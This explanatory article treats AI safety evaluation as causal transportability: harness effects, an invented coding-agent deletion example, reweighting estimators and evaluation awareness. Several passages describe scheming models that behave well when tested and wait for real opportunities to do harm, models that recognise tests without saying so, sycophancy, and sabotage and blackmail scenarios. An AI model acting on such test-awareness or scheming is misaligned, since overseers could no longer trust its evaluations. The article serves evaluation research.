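- *ReAct*, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools;
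- *a critic*, a second copy of the model that reviews the first answer and may prompt one revision;
- *map-reduce*, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model, and combines the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, the share rated safe was 75.9 percent for direct questions, 75.1 percent with ReAct and 75.0 percent with a critic. With map-reduce it was 68.6 percent, 7.3 points lower than for direct questions (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras also expresses this drop as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine equal to one divided by the increase in risk. Here it is 1/0.073, or about 14, so map-reduce produced one more unsafe answer than direct questioning for about every 14 questions.

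That figure is specific to this mix of benchmarks. The number needed to harm was 5 on the truthfulness benchmark and 12 on the bias benchmark, while sycophancy hardly changed and refusals improved. "Harm" is a strong word for some of these answers, since on the truthfulness benchmark it means choosing a false answer to a factual question.

Much of the drop seems to have occurred because map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. In a sample of recorded runs, Gringras found markers of answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the parts. When he added the options back for 200 bias and truthfulness items, four of the five models he tried recovered 40 to 91 percent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The repaired prompts also told the models to consider the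 options, so that instruction may explain part of the recovery.

This fits the complete-input argument, because the weights were the same but the calls that did the work received a different question. It also suggests using variables that describe the model's input, such as whether it still includes the answer options, rather than the name of the harness. For the coding agent, a useful variable might be whether an instruction like "don't touch anything outside this folder" reaches the sub-agent that runs the commands. This could differ between two versions of one harness and be the same in two harnesses with different names.

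The effect of a harness also depends on the model. On the same sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of safe responses by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaged over the models, the change was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. A developer therefore can't apply a harness effect measured on one model to another. Gringras found that the choice of harness explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark, but effects in opposite directions partly cancel in the harness figure. He concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

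Instructions inside a harness can affect accuracy even when the harness's structure stays the same. In another experiment, on 300 bias items, Gringras varied how insistently these instructions told the model to check for bias. The most insistent version reduced accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The mildest version changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

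These experiments are closer to deployment than asking a model a bare question, but still some way from it. The tools in the main study were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and the benchmarks scored answers, not actions such as deleting files. Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build much of the testing software. With Opus excluded, the drop under map-reduce was 5.6 points.

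Permissions are sometimes easier to handle than the rest of the harness. Evaluators never test the coding agent without write access, but they don't need to measure the deletion rate for that case, because it is zero as long as the agent can't bypass the permission system.

### Longer conversations

In a longer conversation, the user responds to the model and the model to the user. Drawing one node for each would create a loop, which a causal graph does not allow, so the analyst draws each turn separately:

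first message → first answer → second message → second answer.

Selection nodes can point at the user's first or second message. The second message is a mediator because the model's first answer influences it. So, as with session length, logs of an older model may not show how users will respond to the new one.

Tests often leave out the first answer's effect on the second message. If evaluators write the second message in advance, it can't depend on the first answer, so the arrow between them is missing in the test setting. A selection node at the second message can represent this difference between test and deployment.

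Further turns can change the result, and a test with one message per conversation would miss this effect. *Ask Don't Tell* cites earlier work in which models became more likely to agree with incorrect reasoning when users argued back. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions that a model answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the answer options. It then counted how many of those answers a user could overturn by stating a wrong opinion. In all three models tested, opinions given over several rounds overturned more answers than a single opinion did.

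### Graders and model versions

So far Y has stood for what the model does, but evaluators only have a score, which also depends on the grader. If the grader differs between test and deployment, a selection node points directly at the score, and grouping sessions by task or permission can't correct for the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore require that the same response to the same task get the same score in both settings, unless the setting is part of what the evaluators are scoring.

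Graders can disagree substantially. In the sycophancy experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave systematically higher scores than GPT-5 to the same answers, although the effect of wording held under both graders. Gringras found that if he had identified refusals by keywords instead of using a language model as judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. A faulty text-matching rule also produced a false gap of 48 points. He caught the error by reading the responses alongside their scores.

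Deployment often has no grader. In testing, evaluators can compare the coding agent's disk before and after a session, but in deployment the company may learn of a deletion only when a user notices the missing file and complains. The recorded deletion rate would then be lower in deployment even if the agent deleted files just as often. If its users allow it, the company could run the evaluators' check on a random sample of real sessions.

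Reweighting tasks cannot correct for a change of model version. If evaluators tested version m and the company releases m′, the test measured the effect of do(m), but the company needs the effect of do(m′). The company has to test m′ or give a reason to think that the two versions behave alike.

Such a change can happen unintentionally. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy records that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced the answers. Versions can also differ considerably. GPT-4o was far more sycophantic than GPT-5 in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues. A developer who compresses the weights or adds a safety filter after testing has also changed the system, and should repeat at least part of the test.

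### Real power to do harm

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that however realistic a test becomes, the model will still have less power to do harm in it than in deployment. Evaluators must limit that power to keep the test safe, while a useful deployment has to give the model some real power to act. Suppose a developer worries that a model may be scheming, which means behaving well under test while waiting for a chance to pursue aims of its own. A test is reassuring only to the extent that such a model can't tell it from deployment, and a capable model could look for signs that its power is real. It would need to recognise only some of the deployments in which it has a good opportunity to do harm.

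The post does not use a causal graph, but the argument can be drawn as one:

S → K → C → Y.

K is whether the model has real power to do harm, C is the evidence of this in its input, and Y is harmful behaviour. By the complete-input argument, K can affect the model's behaviour only through C. Conditioning on K doesn't help, because the model never has real power in the test. The developer must either keep the evidence out of the input, which removes the arrow from K to C, or show that the model would behave the same way regardless of the evidence.

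Realism aims at the arrow from K to C, and it does achieve something. Anthropic reported that more plausible scenarios lowered the rate of test recognition in a run with ten models. Readers of the LessWrong post suggested ways to go further:

- *Compare a fake test with a fake deployment.* If the model behaves alike in both, perhaps it can't tell them apart. But both are safe, and a capable model could recognise both as tests. The comparison is informative only if the fakes are at least as easy to tell apart as the real settings, which is hard to establish.
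- *Replay real data.* Evaluators could start from an earlier model's conversations in deployment and invent the responses to the new model's commands. But the new model may have uses that the old one never had.
- *Vary the realism.* Evaluators could begin with obvious tests and make them more realistic until the model no longer recognises them. But a model that anticipated this could pretend not to notice.

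The same team's follow-up, *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, proposes using trusted human experts instead of the untrusted model. With help from language models, they would work in two kinds of environment, one that resembles a test and one with real access to the internet and computing clusters. If the experts can't tell which is which, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. The team would also train a classifier on records of the experts' work, in case a language model can detect clues in text that people miss.

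The team concedes that this would be expensive, that it would not work for models well beyond human ability, and that a model might explore its surroundings in ways the experts would not think of. A commenter also objected that a released model may run a billion times and could wait for the one situation too elaborate to be a test. A much smaller number of test environments can't show how convincing that situation would be.

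The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the general problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". AI systems have to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but nobody can safely test directly whether they will. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he adds that a system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it meets, not on every conceivable one. A business has some control over those inputs because it can withhold permissions that the coding agent does not need. This brings deployment closer to the test but limits what the agent can do.

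## How is a deployment rate computed from test results?

The transport formula for the coding agent is easier to work through with two changes to the example. First, the evaluators now withhold write access in most runs to see whether the agent finds a way around the restriction. Second, the agent sometimes does find a way, because it can still run a project's own scripts, and some of those delete files.

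The numbers in this example, including the deletion rates below, are invented. In the test, half the tasks are infeasible and 10 percent of runs have write access. In deployment, 5 percent of tasks are infeasible and 60 percent of sessions have write access. Task feasibility and write access are independent in both settings, so infeasible tasks with write access make up 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 percent of deployment sessions.

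| Task and permission | Deletion rate | Share of test | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible, write access | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| Infeasible, no write access | 10% | 45% | 2% |
| Feasible, write access | 2.8% | 5% | 57% |
| Feasible, no write access | 0.8% | 45% | 38% |

Each row is a *stratum*, a group of cases that share the same values of the conditioning variables. The raw test rate weights the strata by their shares of the test:

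0.05 × 30 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 2.8 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 6.5 percent.

Multiplying this rate by the expected number of sessions gives a good estimate if users' queries fail as often as the test prompts do. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this kind of calculation, multiplying a failure rate averaged over 90 prompts by a volume of queries to get an expected number of incidents. For the coding agent, the multiplication predicts 65,000 sessions with deletions in every million, more than twice the true number.

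Suppose the developer notices that the test has too many infeasible tasks, and corrects for that alone. Among infeasible tasks in the test, 10 percent of runs have write access, so the deletion rate is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 percent. Among feasible tasks it is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1 percent. Weighting these two rates by the deployment shares gives

0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.55 percent.

Conditioning on both variables, which together are S-admissible in this diagram, gives

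0.03 × 30 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.57 × 2.8 + 0.38 × 0.8 = 3.0 percent.

The partial correction gives about half the true rate because the 12 percent and 1 percent rates are for an agent with write access in one run out of ten. In deployment, the agent has write access in six sessions out of ten, which would raise the rates to 22 percent and 2 percent.

The raw rate of 6.5 percent contained two errors that partly cancelled. The test included too many infeasible tasks, which raised the rate, and gave too little write access, which lowered it. Correcting only for the infeasible tasks makes the estimate too low. Correcting only for permissions is worse, because it gives 12 percent, which is four times the true rate and further from it than the raw rate was. A developer who has adjusted for one known difference therefore can't assume that the estimate has moved closer to the truth.

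### What has to be measured in deployment

From deployment the developer needs only P*(z, t), the share of sessions in each stratum.

Write access is easy to count because the software records it. Feasibility is harder, since somebody has to read a session and judge whether the task could have been done. Suppose a classifier flags every infeasible task but also flags 5 percent of the feasible ones. It will label 9.75 percent of tasks infeasible, instead of the true 5 percent, and the predicted deletion rate will rise from 3.0 to almost 4 percent. The developer should check a sample of the classifier's labels by hand, because when feasible tasks are much more common than infeasible ones, even a small error rate on them can produce many false labels relative to the number of infeasible tasks.

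The two shares are also not enough if task feasibility and write access are related. If 5 percent of sessions still have infeasible tasks and 60 percent still have write access, but users grant write access in only a fifth of the infeasible sessions, the deployment rate is 2.6 percent. Counting sessions in each of the four combinations of feasibility and write access avoids this error and takes no more data.

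Before release, the natural source for the case mix is an earlier model's traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, chooses starting points uniformly at random from this traffic and has the new model continue the conversations. Each kind of conversation appears in the sample about as often as it does in the traffic, so a plain average over the responses has the right weights without anyone having to define strata. One can read this average as the transport formula with the whole conversation so far as the conditioning variable.

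The sample is only as representative as the traffic it comes from. The main forecasts excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer of a coding agent would have to sample its own product's traffic. Outsiders usually have no logs, but predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were weaker but still informative.

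The case mix can also change from one model to the next. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own, in the same simulated environment. Since the model and environment were the same, a difference in misbehaviour between the two sets points to a difference in the conversations. The researchers calculate that if the environment had been simulated perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They had sampled conversations from a long period and later thought the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

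Knowing the size of each stratum doesn't help if the test cases within it are unusual. In an experiment reported in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the language model Grok-3 rewrote each harmful query 25 times. The rewrites kept the meaning but could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Running one infeasible task a thousand times therefore gives a precise rate for that task but little information about infeasible tasks in general. Evaluators need many different tasks in each stratum, and these should vary roughly as users' tasks do.

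### Overlap

Overlap matters because the formula can only use rates that the test has measured. The test must therefore include every kind of case that comes up in deployment. It may also include cases that never come up in deployment, since these get a weight of zero.

Suppose the evaluators never ran feasible tasks with write access. The other three strata contribute 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 percentage points to the deployment rate, but the missing stratum makes up 57 percent of deployment, and its deletion rate is unknown.

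Extrapolating from the three measured rates cannot determine the missing one, the deletion rate for feasible tasks with write access. Among infeasible tasks, write access raises the deletion rate from 10 to 30 percent. If it also adds 20 percentage points for feasible tasks, the missing rate is 20.8 percent and the deployment rate is about 13 percent. If it triples the rate instead, the missing rate is 2.4 percent and the deployment rate is 2.8 percent. Both assumptions fit the measured rates perfectly. The second is nearly right in this example, but the test data give no reason to prefer it.

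The best remedy is usually to run the missing cases, since the evaluators decide what goes into the test. The developer could also keep the agent out of untested cases for now. If neither is possible, as with an agent that never has real power to do harm in a test, the developer can still calculate bounds on the deployment rate.

Even when there is overlap, some strata may have few test runs. In a test of 1,000 runs, only about 50 would be feasible tasks with write access, although this stratum accounts for more than half of all deletions in deployment. There is a 24 percent chance that none of those 50 runs includes a deletion, and the estimate would then be about 1.4 percent. The corrected rate has a standard error (its random variation from one test to another) of about 1.4 percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of 3.0 percent. If the evaluators chose their 1,000 runs in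 deployment proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 points. But they would then have only 30 runs of the most dangerous combination, infeasible tasks with write access, so a test designed to predict the overall rate is poorly suited to studying the worst behaviour.

*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), a paper on learning from data in other domains, studies a theoretical version of this problem. When the mechanism behind the outcome is the same in source and target, and every combination of input and outcome has probability at least ε > 0, a large source dataset can make predictions in the target accurate. The paper's error bound has ε² in the denominator, so it loosens quickly as the rarest combination gets rarer, although the paper notes that the bound can be improved. When the outcome's mechanism differs, the source data provide no information about the outcome for a given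 input in the target, however much overlap there is.

Every added variable makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 strata, so a test of 1,000 runs has less than one run per stratum on average.

### Weighting, modelling and doubly robust estimation

When strata are too small to average over, statisticians can use *weighting* or *outcome modelling*. In weighting, each test run gets a weight equal to its stratum's share of deployment divided by its share of the test. A run on a feasible task with write access gets 0.57 / 0.05 = 11.4, and a run on an infeasible task without it gets 0.02 / 0.45, or about 0.04. The weighted average of the outcomes is the estimated deployment rate. In outcome modelling, they train a model on the test runs to predict the outcome from the features of a case, then average its predictions over a sample of deployment cases.

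With four well-filled strata, weighting and outcome modeling both give the same 3.0 percent as the formula. With text, the two methods can give different results. The weights then depend on how much more likely a given piece of text is in deployment than in the test. That ratio must be estimated, and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the result. An outcome model gives smoother estimates, but it may be wrong about the cases that the test contains too few of.

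*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* combines the two. Its subject is ratings of AI systems' outputs, such as how harmful or helpful people find an answer, and it deals with two ways in which the collected ratings can be unrepresentative:

- *Covariate shift*: the raters and the conversations differ from those in deployment. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, for example.
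- *Selection bias*: some ratings are missing, and not at random. Raters may refuse to judge disturbing content or fail an attention check.

Alongside the human ratings, the method uses *persona ratings*, which come from a language model told to answer as a person of a certain age, education and so on. These are cheap enough to collect for every deployment case. They are also often wrong, so the method treats them only as one more feature for predicting what a human would say. The estimate of the average rating in deployment is

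θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σ_i μ̂(W_i, Ŷ_i) + (1/N_s) Σ_j α̂(W_j, C_j) [Y_j − μ̂(W_j, Ŷ_j)].

The first sum runs over the N_t target cases and the second over the N_s source cases. W describes the rater and the content, Y is the human rating, and Ŷ is the persona rating. The outcome model μ̂ predicts the human rating. C is 1 if the rater gave a rating and 0 otherwise. The weight α̂ estimates the ratio of a case's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, divided by the probability that the rater completes the rating.

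The first sum is ordinary outcome modelling. The second takes the model's errors on the source cases, where human ratings exist, and weights them to represent the target. The coding agent shows what this achieves. Suppose the outcome model ignores permissions and predicts 12 percent for infeasible tasks and 1 percent for feasible ones. Averaged over deployment, its predictions come to 1.55 percent, as before. But with correct weights the second sum is

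0.03 × (30 − 12) + 0.02 × (10 − 12) + 0.57 × (2.8 − 1) + 0.38 × (0.8 − 1) = 1.45 points,

and the total is 3.0 percent. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average out to zero within each stratum, the second sum vanishes, and the total is again 3.0. This is why statisticians call the estimator *doubly robust*: one of its two parts can be wrong. In practice both are somewhat wrong, and what matters is the product of the two errors, which has to shrink faster than 1/√N_t for the confidence intervals to be valid.

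But if both parts ignore permissions, the weighted errors cancel and the answer is again 1.55 percent. Double robustness protects against estimating the right quantities badly, but not against leaving out a variable that nobody recorded. The paper therefore assumes that a given kind of rater gives a given kind of content the same ratings in both settings. In a selection diagram, this means that no selection node points at the rating.

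The paper tested the estimator on three datasets. The first was entirely synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from a collection called PRISM, with GPT-5 replacing human raters and scoring helpfulness from 1 to 100. Users in the source conversations had been asked to raise controversial topics, while users in the target conversations had no such guidance, a difference similar to that between a safety test and ordinary use. The third, DICES, had 300 conversations with real human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. The table gives each method's average error and, in brackets, its coverage, the percentage of trials in which a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value.

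| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average of human ratings | 0.73 (6%) | 1.30 (0%) | 0.10 (0%) |
| Weighting alone | 0.48 (0%) | 25.49 (0%) | 0.17 (7%) |
| Outcome model alone | 0.06 (44%) | 0.83 (2%) | 0.05 (4%) |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated in two parts | 0.07 (85%) | 0.68 (82%) | 0.05 (32%) |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 0.03 (100%) | 0.46 (93%) | 0.02 (86%) |

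Weighting alone did worse than no correction on both datasets with real conversations, and on PRISM it was off by a quarter of the scale. The last two rows differ only in how they get the weights. The usual method estimates the shift in cases and the chance of a completed rating separately, then divides one by the other, which is unstable when the divisor is small. The better method learns the ratio in one step, using a training objective called a Riesz loss.

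These results are encouraging for the method, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform in real deployments. The researchers created the shifts, so they knew the assumptions about the ratings held. Most of the persona ratings were human ratings with artificial errors added. Even under these controlled conditions, coverage on DICES was 86 percent instead of the intended 95. Applying the estimator to an agent's actions would be a further step. For the coding agent, a lightweight automated check of each transcript might replace the persona rating.

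### Combining several studies

A developer often has several partial studies instead of one complete test. Averaging their results, as a standard meta-analysis does, makes little sense if each study differs from deployment in its own way. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* describes an alternative called meta-transportability, which takes from each study only the part that carries over to deployment. Combining two studies this way can be enough to compute the deployment rate even when neither study is sufficient alone.

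The paper's example is abstract, but it has the same form as the earlier problem about session length, in which users interrupt a persistent new agent and evaluators don't. Suppose the developer runs a small pilot in which real users work on scratch copies of their projects. The pilot shows how long sessions last with the new model, but deletions in it mean little because nobody minds losing a scratch copy. The sandbox shows how often the agent deletes files in sessions of each length, but its sessions are too long. Writing L for session length, the combined formula is

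P*(y|do(m)) = Σ_l P_sandbox(y|do(m), l) P_pilot(l|do(m)).

In an invented example, the agent deletes files in 1 percent of short sandbox sessions and 6 percent of long ones. If 80 percent of sandbox sessions are long, the raw rate is 5 percent. If 30 percent of pilot sessions are long, the predicted deployment rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 percent. This prediction assumes that pilot users interrupt sessions as other users will, that the agent deletes files in the sandbox as often as it would elsewhere in sessions of the same length, and that no hidden factor affects both session length and deletion, as a neglected project could.

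*General Transportability of Soft Interventions* extends the theory to *soft* interventions, which set a variable by a rule instead of fixing it at one value. In a worked example, the formula takes one factor from each of two source experiments, a third from the chosen rule, and only the distribution of a background variable from the target. A permission policy is such a rule. If the company never granted write access for infeasible tasks, and could recognise them reliably, the shares in the first table would change from 3 and 2 percent to 0 and 5, and the predicted deletion rate would fall from 3.0 to 2.4 percent. The developer can calculate this before anyone uses the policy because the stratum rates stay the same.

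Sometimes the experiment measured the wrong outcome. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, consider a case in which an experiment on X recorded only an intermediate variable Z, while X, Z and the outcome Y are all available in observational data. If Z blocks every non-causal path between X and Y, then

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z|do(x)).

Treating each experiment as if it came from a separate source domain lets existing transportability algorithms search for a formula. The first factor is P(y|x, z) rather than P(y|z) because the relation between the intermediate variable Z and the outcome Y may depend on X.

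### When separate findings do not form a chain

That dependence is easy to overlook when different people ran the studies. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines a common argument for using AI in legal work. One study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts. Another finds that lawyers who review the drafts catch most of the defects. These findings seem to imply that a high-scoring system with human review will produce very few defective documents.

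Let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and F the state of the final document. Then

P(F|B) = Σ_d P(F|D=d, B) P(D=d|B).

The first study gives P(D|B), but the second gives P(F|D), which does not condition on B. The two can be combined if, once the state of the draft is known, the score gives no further information about whether the review succeeds. This condition fails if, for instance, better systems make more fluent mistakes that reviewers are more likely to trust.

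In one of Reynolds's counterexamples, reviewers catch 90 percent of defects across all systems. High-scoring systems mostly omit a relevant case, which reviewers can't detect from the page, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can look up. Suppose each system writes 1,000 drafts. The high-scoring system has 100 defective drafts, of which reviewers catch 60, and the low-scoring system has 400, of which they catch 390. Overall they catch 450 out of 500, or 90 percent. Multiplying each system's defect rate by the overall miss rate of 10 percent predicts that 1 percent of the high-scoring system's final documents and 4 percent of the low-scoring system's will be defective. The actual rates are 4 percent for the high-scoring system and 1 percent for the low-scoring one. The prediction is wrong even though both studies were accurate and covered the same systems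 and requests.

A developer could make the same mistake with the coding agent by multiplying its rate of attempted deletions by the share of attempts that human approvers let through. A newer model may attempt fewer deletions but explain them more persuasively, so approvers may let a larger share through.

In another counterexample, a model in one study answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers in a second study catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. If the application misses a controlling case on a fifth of requests, a fifth of the final memos can be defective even though both findings are true, because neither study covered missing cases.

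As a remedy, Reynolds proposes recording each study's evaluated system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period, and comparing these wherever one study's conclusion is meant to be used in the next. This comparison reveals the second kind of failure. Detecting the first kind requires knowledge of the subject, because the descriptions match, and data that the original study may not have published, such as catch rates for each type of defect.

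Measuring the last link directly is often simpler. Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm that tests an application on its own past requests and scores the memos after review. Review reduces the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 in 200 for questions about termination clauses, but only from 52 to 18 in 200 for questions about reasonable notice. The pooled rate after review, 19 in 400, doesn't describe either use. With separate rates, the firm can approve the first use and reject the second without settling whether the benchmark predicts anything.

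Published averages can hide large differences in the results behind them. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions in 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Gains and losses on individual questions cancelled, so the median change in the average score was less than one percentage point, even though scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average in the median case. A safety report that gives only the coding agent's 6.5 percent hides the differences between strata in the same way. If every stratum had a deletion rate of 6.5 percent, the test would give the same result, but the deployment rate would be 6.5 percent instead of 3.0. A business that wants to predict the rate for its own mix of tasks and permissions needs the four separate rates and the number of runs behind each.

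## What changes when the model can tell that it is being tested?

The calculations for the coding agent all assumed that it behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. In practice, evaluation awareness already interferes with evaluations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested that the results would not be reliable.

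### Adding the belief to the graph

The coding agent's graph needs two more variables. C stands for cues in the input, such as a folder named after a benchmark or a user whose messages read like a script. B is whether the model has concluded that it is in a test. Calling B a belief is shorthand for information in the model's internal activations, and implies nothing about what the model experiences. The new path is

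S → C → B → Y.

The selection node S points at C because evaluators and users produce different inputs. There is no direct arrow from S to B because, by the complete-input argument, the setting can affect the model only through its input. The papers discussed below study these relationships without selection diagrams, so the graph is a translation of their ideas into Pearl and Bareinboim's notation.

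Conditioning on B blocks this path, and that would be enough if cues were the only thing that influenced B. But the task itself can also look like a test. An agent whose user wants it to rewrite its own monitoring software may suspect a test however realistic the surroundings are, and such a task also gives it more ways to do damage. If F stands for features of the task such as its apparent stakes, the graph also contains

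B ← F → Y.

B is now a collider on the path S → C → B ← F → Y, and conditioning on B alone opens that path. Suppose half the tasks have high stakes in both settings. An agent that believes it is in a test misbehaves in 4 percent of high-stakes tasks and never in the rest. In the sandbox, obvious cues produce the belief equally often for both kinds of task, so the misbehaviour rate among runs with the belief is 2 percent. In deployment those cues are missing and only high-stakes tasks produce the belief, so the rate among sessions with the belief is 4 percent. The agent's behaviour is the same in both settings, given its belief and the stakes. Conditioning on F as well as B blocks the path again, and the formula becomes

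P*(y|do(m)) = Σ_b,f P(y|do(m), b, f) P*(b, f|do(m)).

B is a mediator, like session length, so the developer can't get the weights from logs of an older model. The developer could instead run the new model on old conversations and check whether it believes it is being tested, as long as the replay doesn't itself look like a test.

The formula also assumes that cues (C) affect behaviour (Y) only through the agent's belief about whether it is being tested (B). An unconvincing fake file system might make the agent's task harder whether or not the agent suspects a test. The graph then needs a direct arrow from C to Y, and conditioning on B does not block that path.

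### A worked example

Leave the task features out for a moment, and suppose that the agent misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it believes it is in a test and in 5 percent when it doesn't. It holds the belief in 60 percent of test runs and 2 percent of deployment sessions. (These numbers are invented too.) The misbehaviour rates are

test: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5 = 2.6 percent,

deployment: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 percent.

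The gap between them is a product of two differences:

(0.60 − 0.02) × (5 − 1) = 2.3 percentage points.

The correction to the test rate depends on two factors, how much more often the model believes it is being tested in tests than in deployment and how much that belief changes its behaviour. If either factor is zero, the test rate carries over without correction. Even a model that recognised every test would give accurate results if it behaved the same way regardless, so showing that a model recognises a test is not enough to show that the test misleads.

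Evaluators can't observe B directly. They usually look for statements of it in the model's answers or in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Suppose the agent states its belief in only 30 percent of the cases where it holds it, and never otherwise. Then 18 percent of test runs contain a statement, and the misbehaviour rate in those is 1 percent. The other 82 percent mix unstated belief with no belief, and their rate is

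(0.42 × 1 + 0.40 × 5) / 0.82 = 2.95 percent.

In deployment the agent states the belief in 0.6 percent of sessions. Adjusting for stated awareness therefore gives

0.006 × 1 + 0.994 × 2.95 = 2.9 percent,

which closes only about a seventh of the gap. Throwing out every test run in which the agent mentions a test, a natural precaution, gives almost the same answer. The adjustment gets much better if models are candid. At 90 percent stated it gives 4.4 percent.

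### Stated and internal recognition

It is hard to find out how much of its test awareness a real model states, because this requires another way to detect the model's belief that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used on its own models. One copy of the model learns to turn an internal activation into text, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

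Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied this to Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random points in the model's response and generated an explanation of the activation at each. If a grading model found that any of the 50 explanations referred to a test, they counted the model as aware of being tested in that transcript. One evaluation checked whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, so it closely resembles the coding-agent example. The explanations showed signs of awareness in 16 percent of its transcripts, although the model never stated any. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent in ordinary claude.ai conversations from users who had opted in to training.

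Internal awareness exceeded 5 percent in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never stated it. Stated awareness exceeded 5 percent in only one, a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer. In that scenario the internal measure missed some awareness and came out lower than the stated one, apparently because the 50 sampled points often didn't include the short passage in which the model voiced its suspicion.

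The explanations are also sometimes wrong. They include details that aren't in the transcript, and nobody can check their descriptions of the model's beliefs against a known truth. The researchers instead checked whether the measure moved as it should. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they pushed the other way. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some differences were within noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure tracks the model's belief but is not calibrated. A reading of 20 percent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test a fifth of the time, and counting a transcript as aware because of one point in 50 is arbitrary. A developer therefore can't put 16 percent and 1 percent into the transport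 formula as P(b) and P*(b). The figures do support the claim that the first factor in the gap is above zero for this model.

Heidari and colleagues compared stated and internal awareness of being tested in six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found a direction in each model's activations by contrasting 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real users' chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. (AUROC is the chance of ranking a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so guessing scores 0.5.) But on an honesty benchmark, a grading model found no stated awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs. The correlation between how test-like a prompt looked internally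 and whether the model commented on being tested stayed below 0.19, about what a random direction would give. With so few comments, though, a strong relationship would have been hard to detect.

Both kinds of measurement can reflect a prompt's format rather than its purpose, since benchmark questions tend to look different from chats. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify transcripts as evaluation or deployment. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for humans. They then crossed format with purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark items and some test items looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing, because it had mostly been recognising a format. A developer who conditions on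 such a score is conditioning on one of the cues in C instead of B.

### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to separate the two sources of suspicion in the graph. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started from logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the researchers reran these tasks in a simulated environment, where another language model played the user and made up the results of commands. The original and simulated sessions therefore had roughly the same tasks but different environments. The researchers then used the same simulated environment for scenarios that give the model an opportunity for sabotage while it works inside an AI company on research such as making a model less inclined to preserve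 itself.

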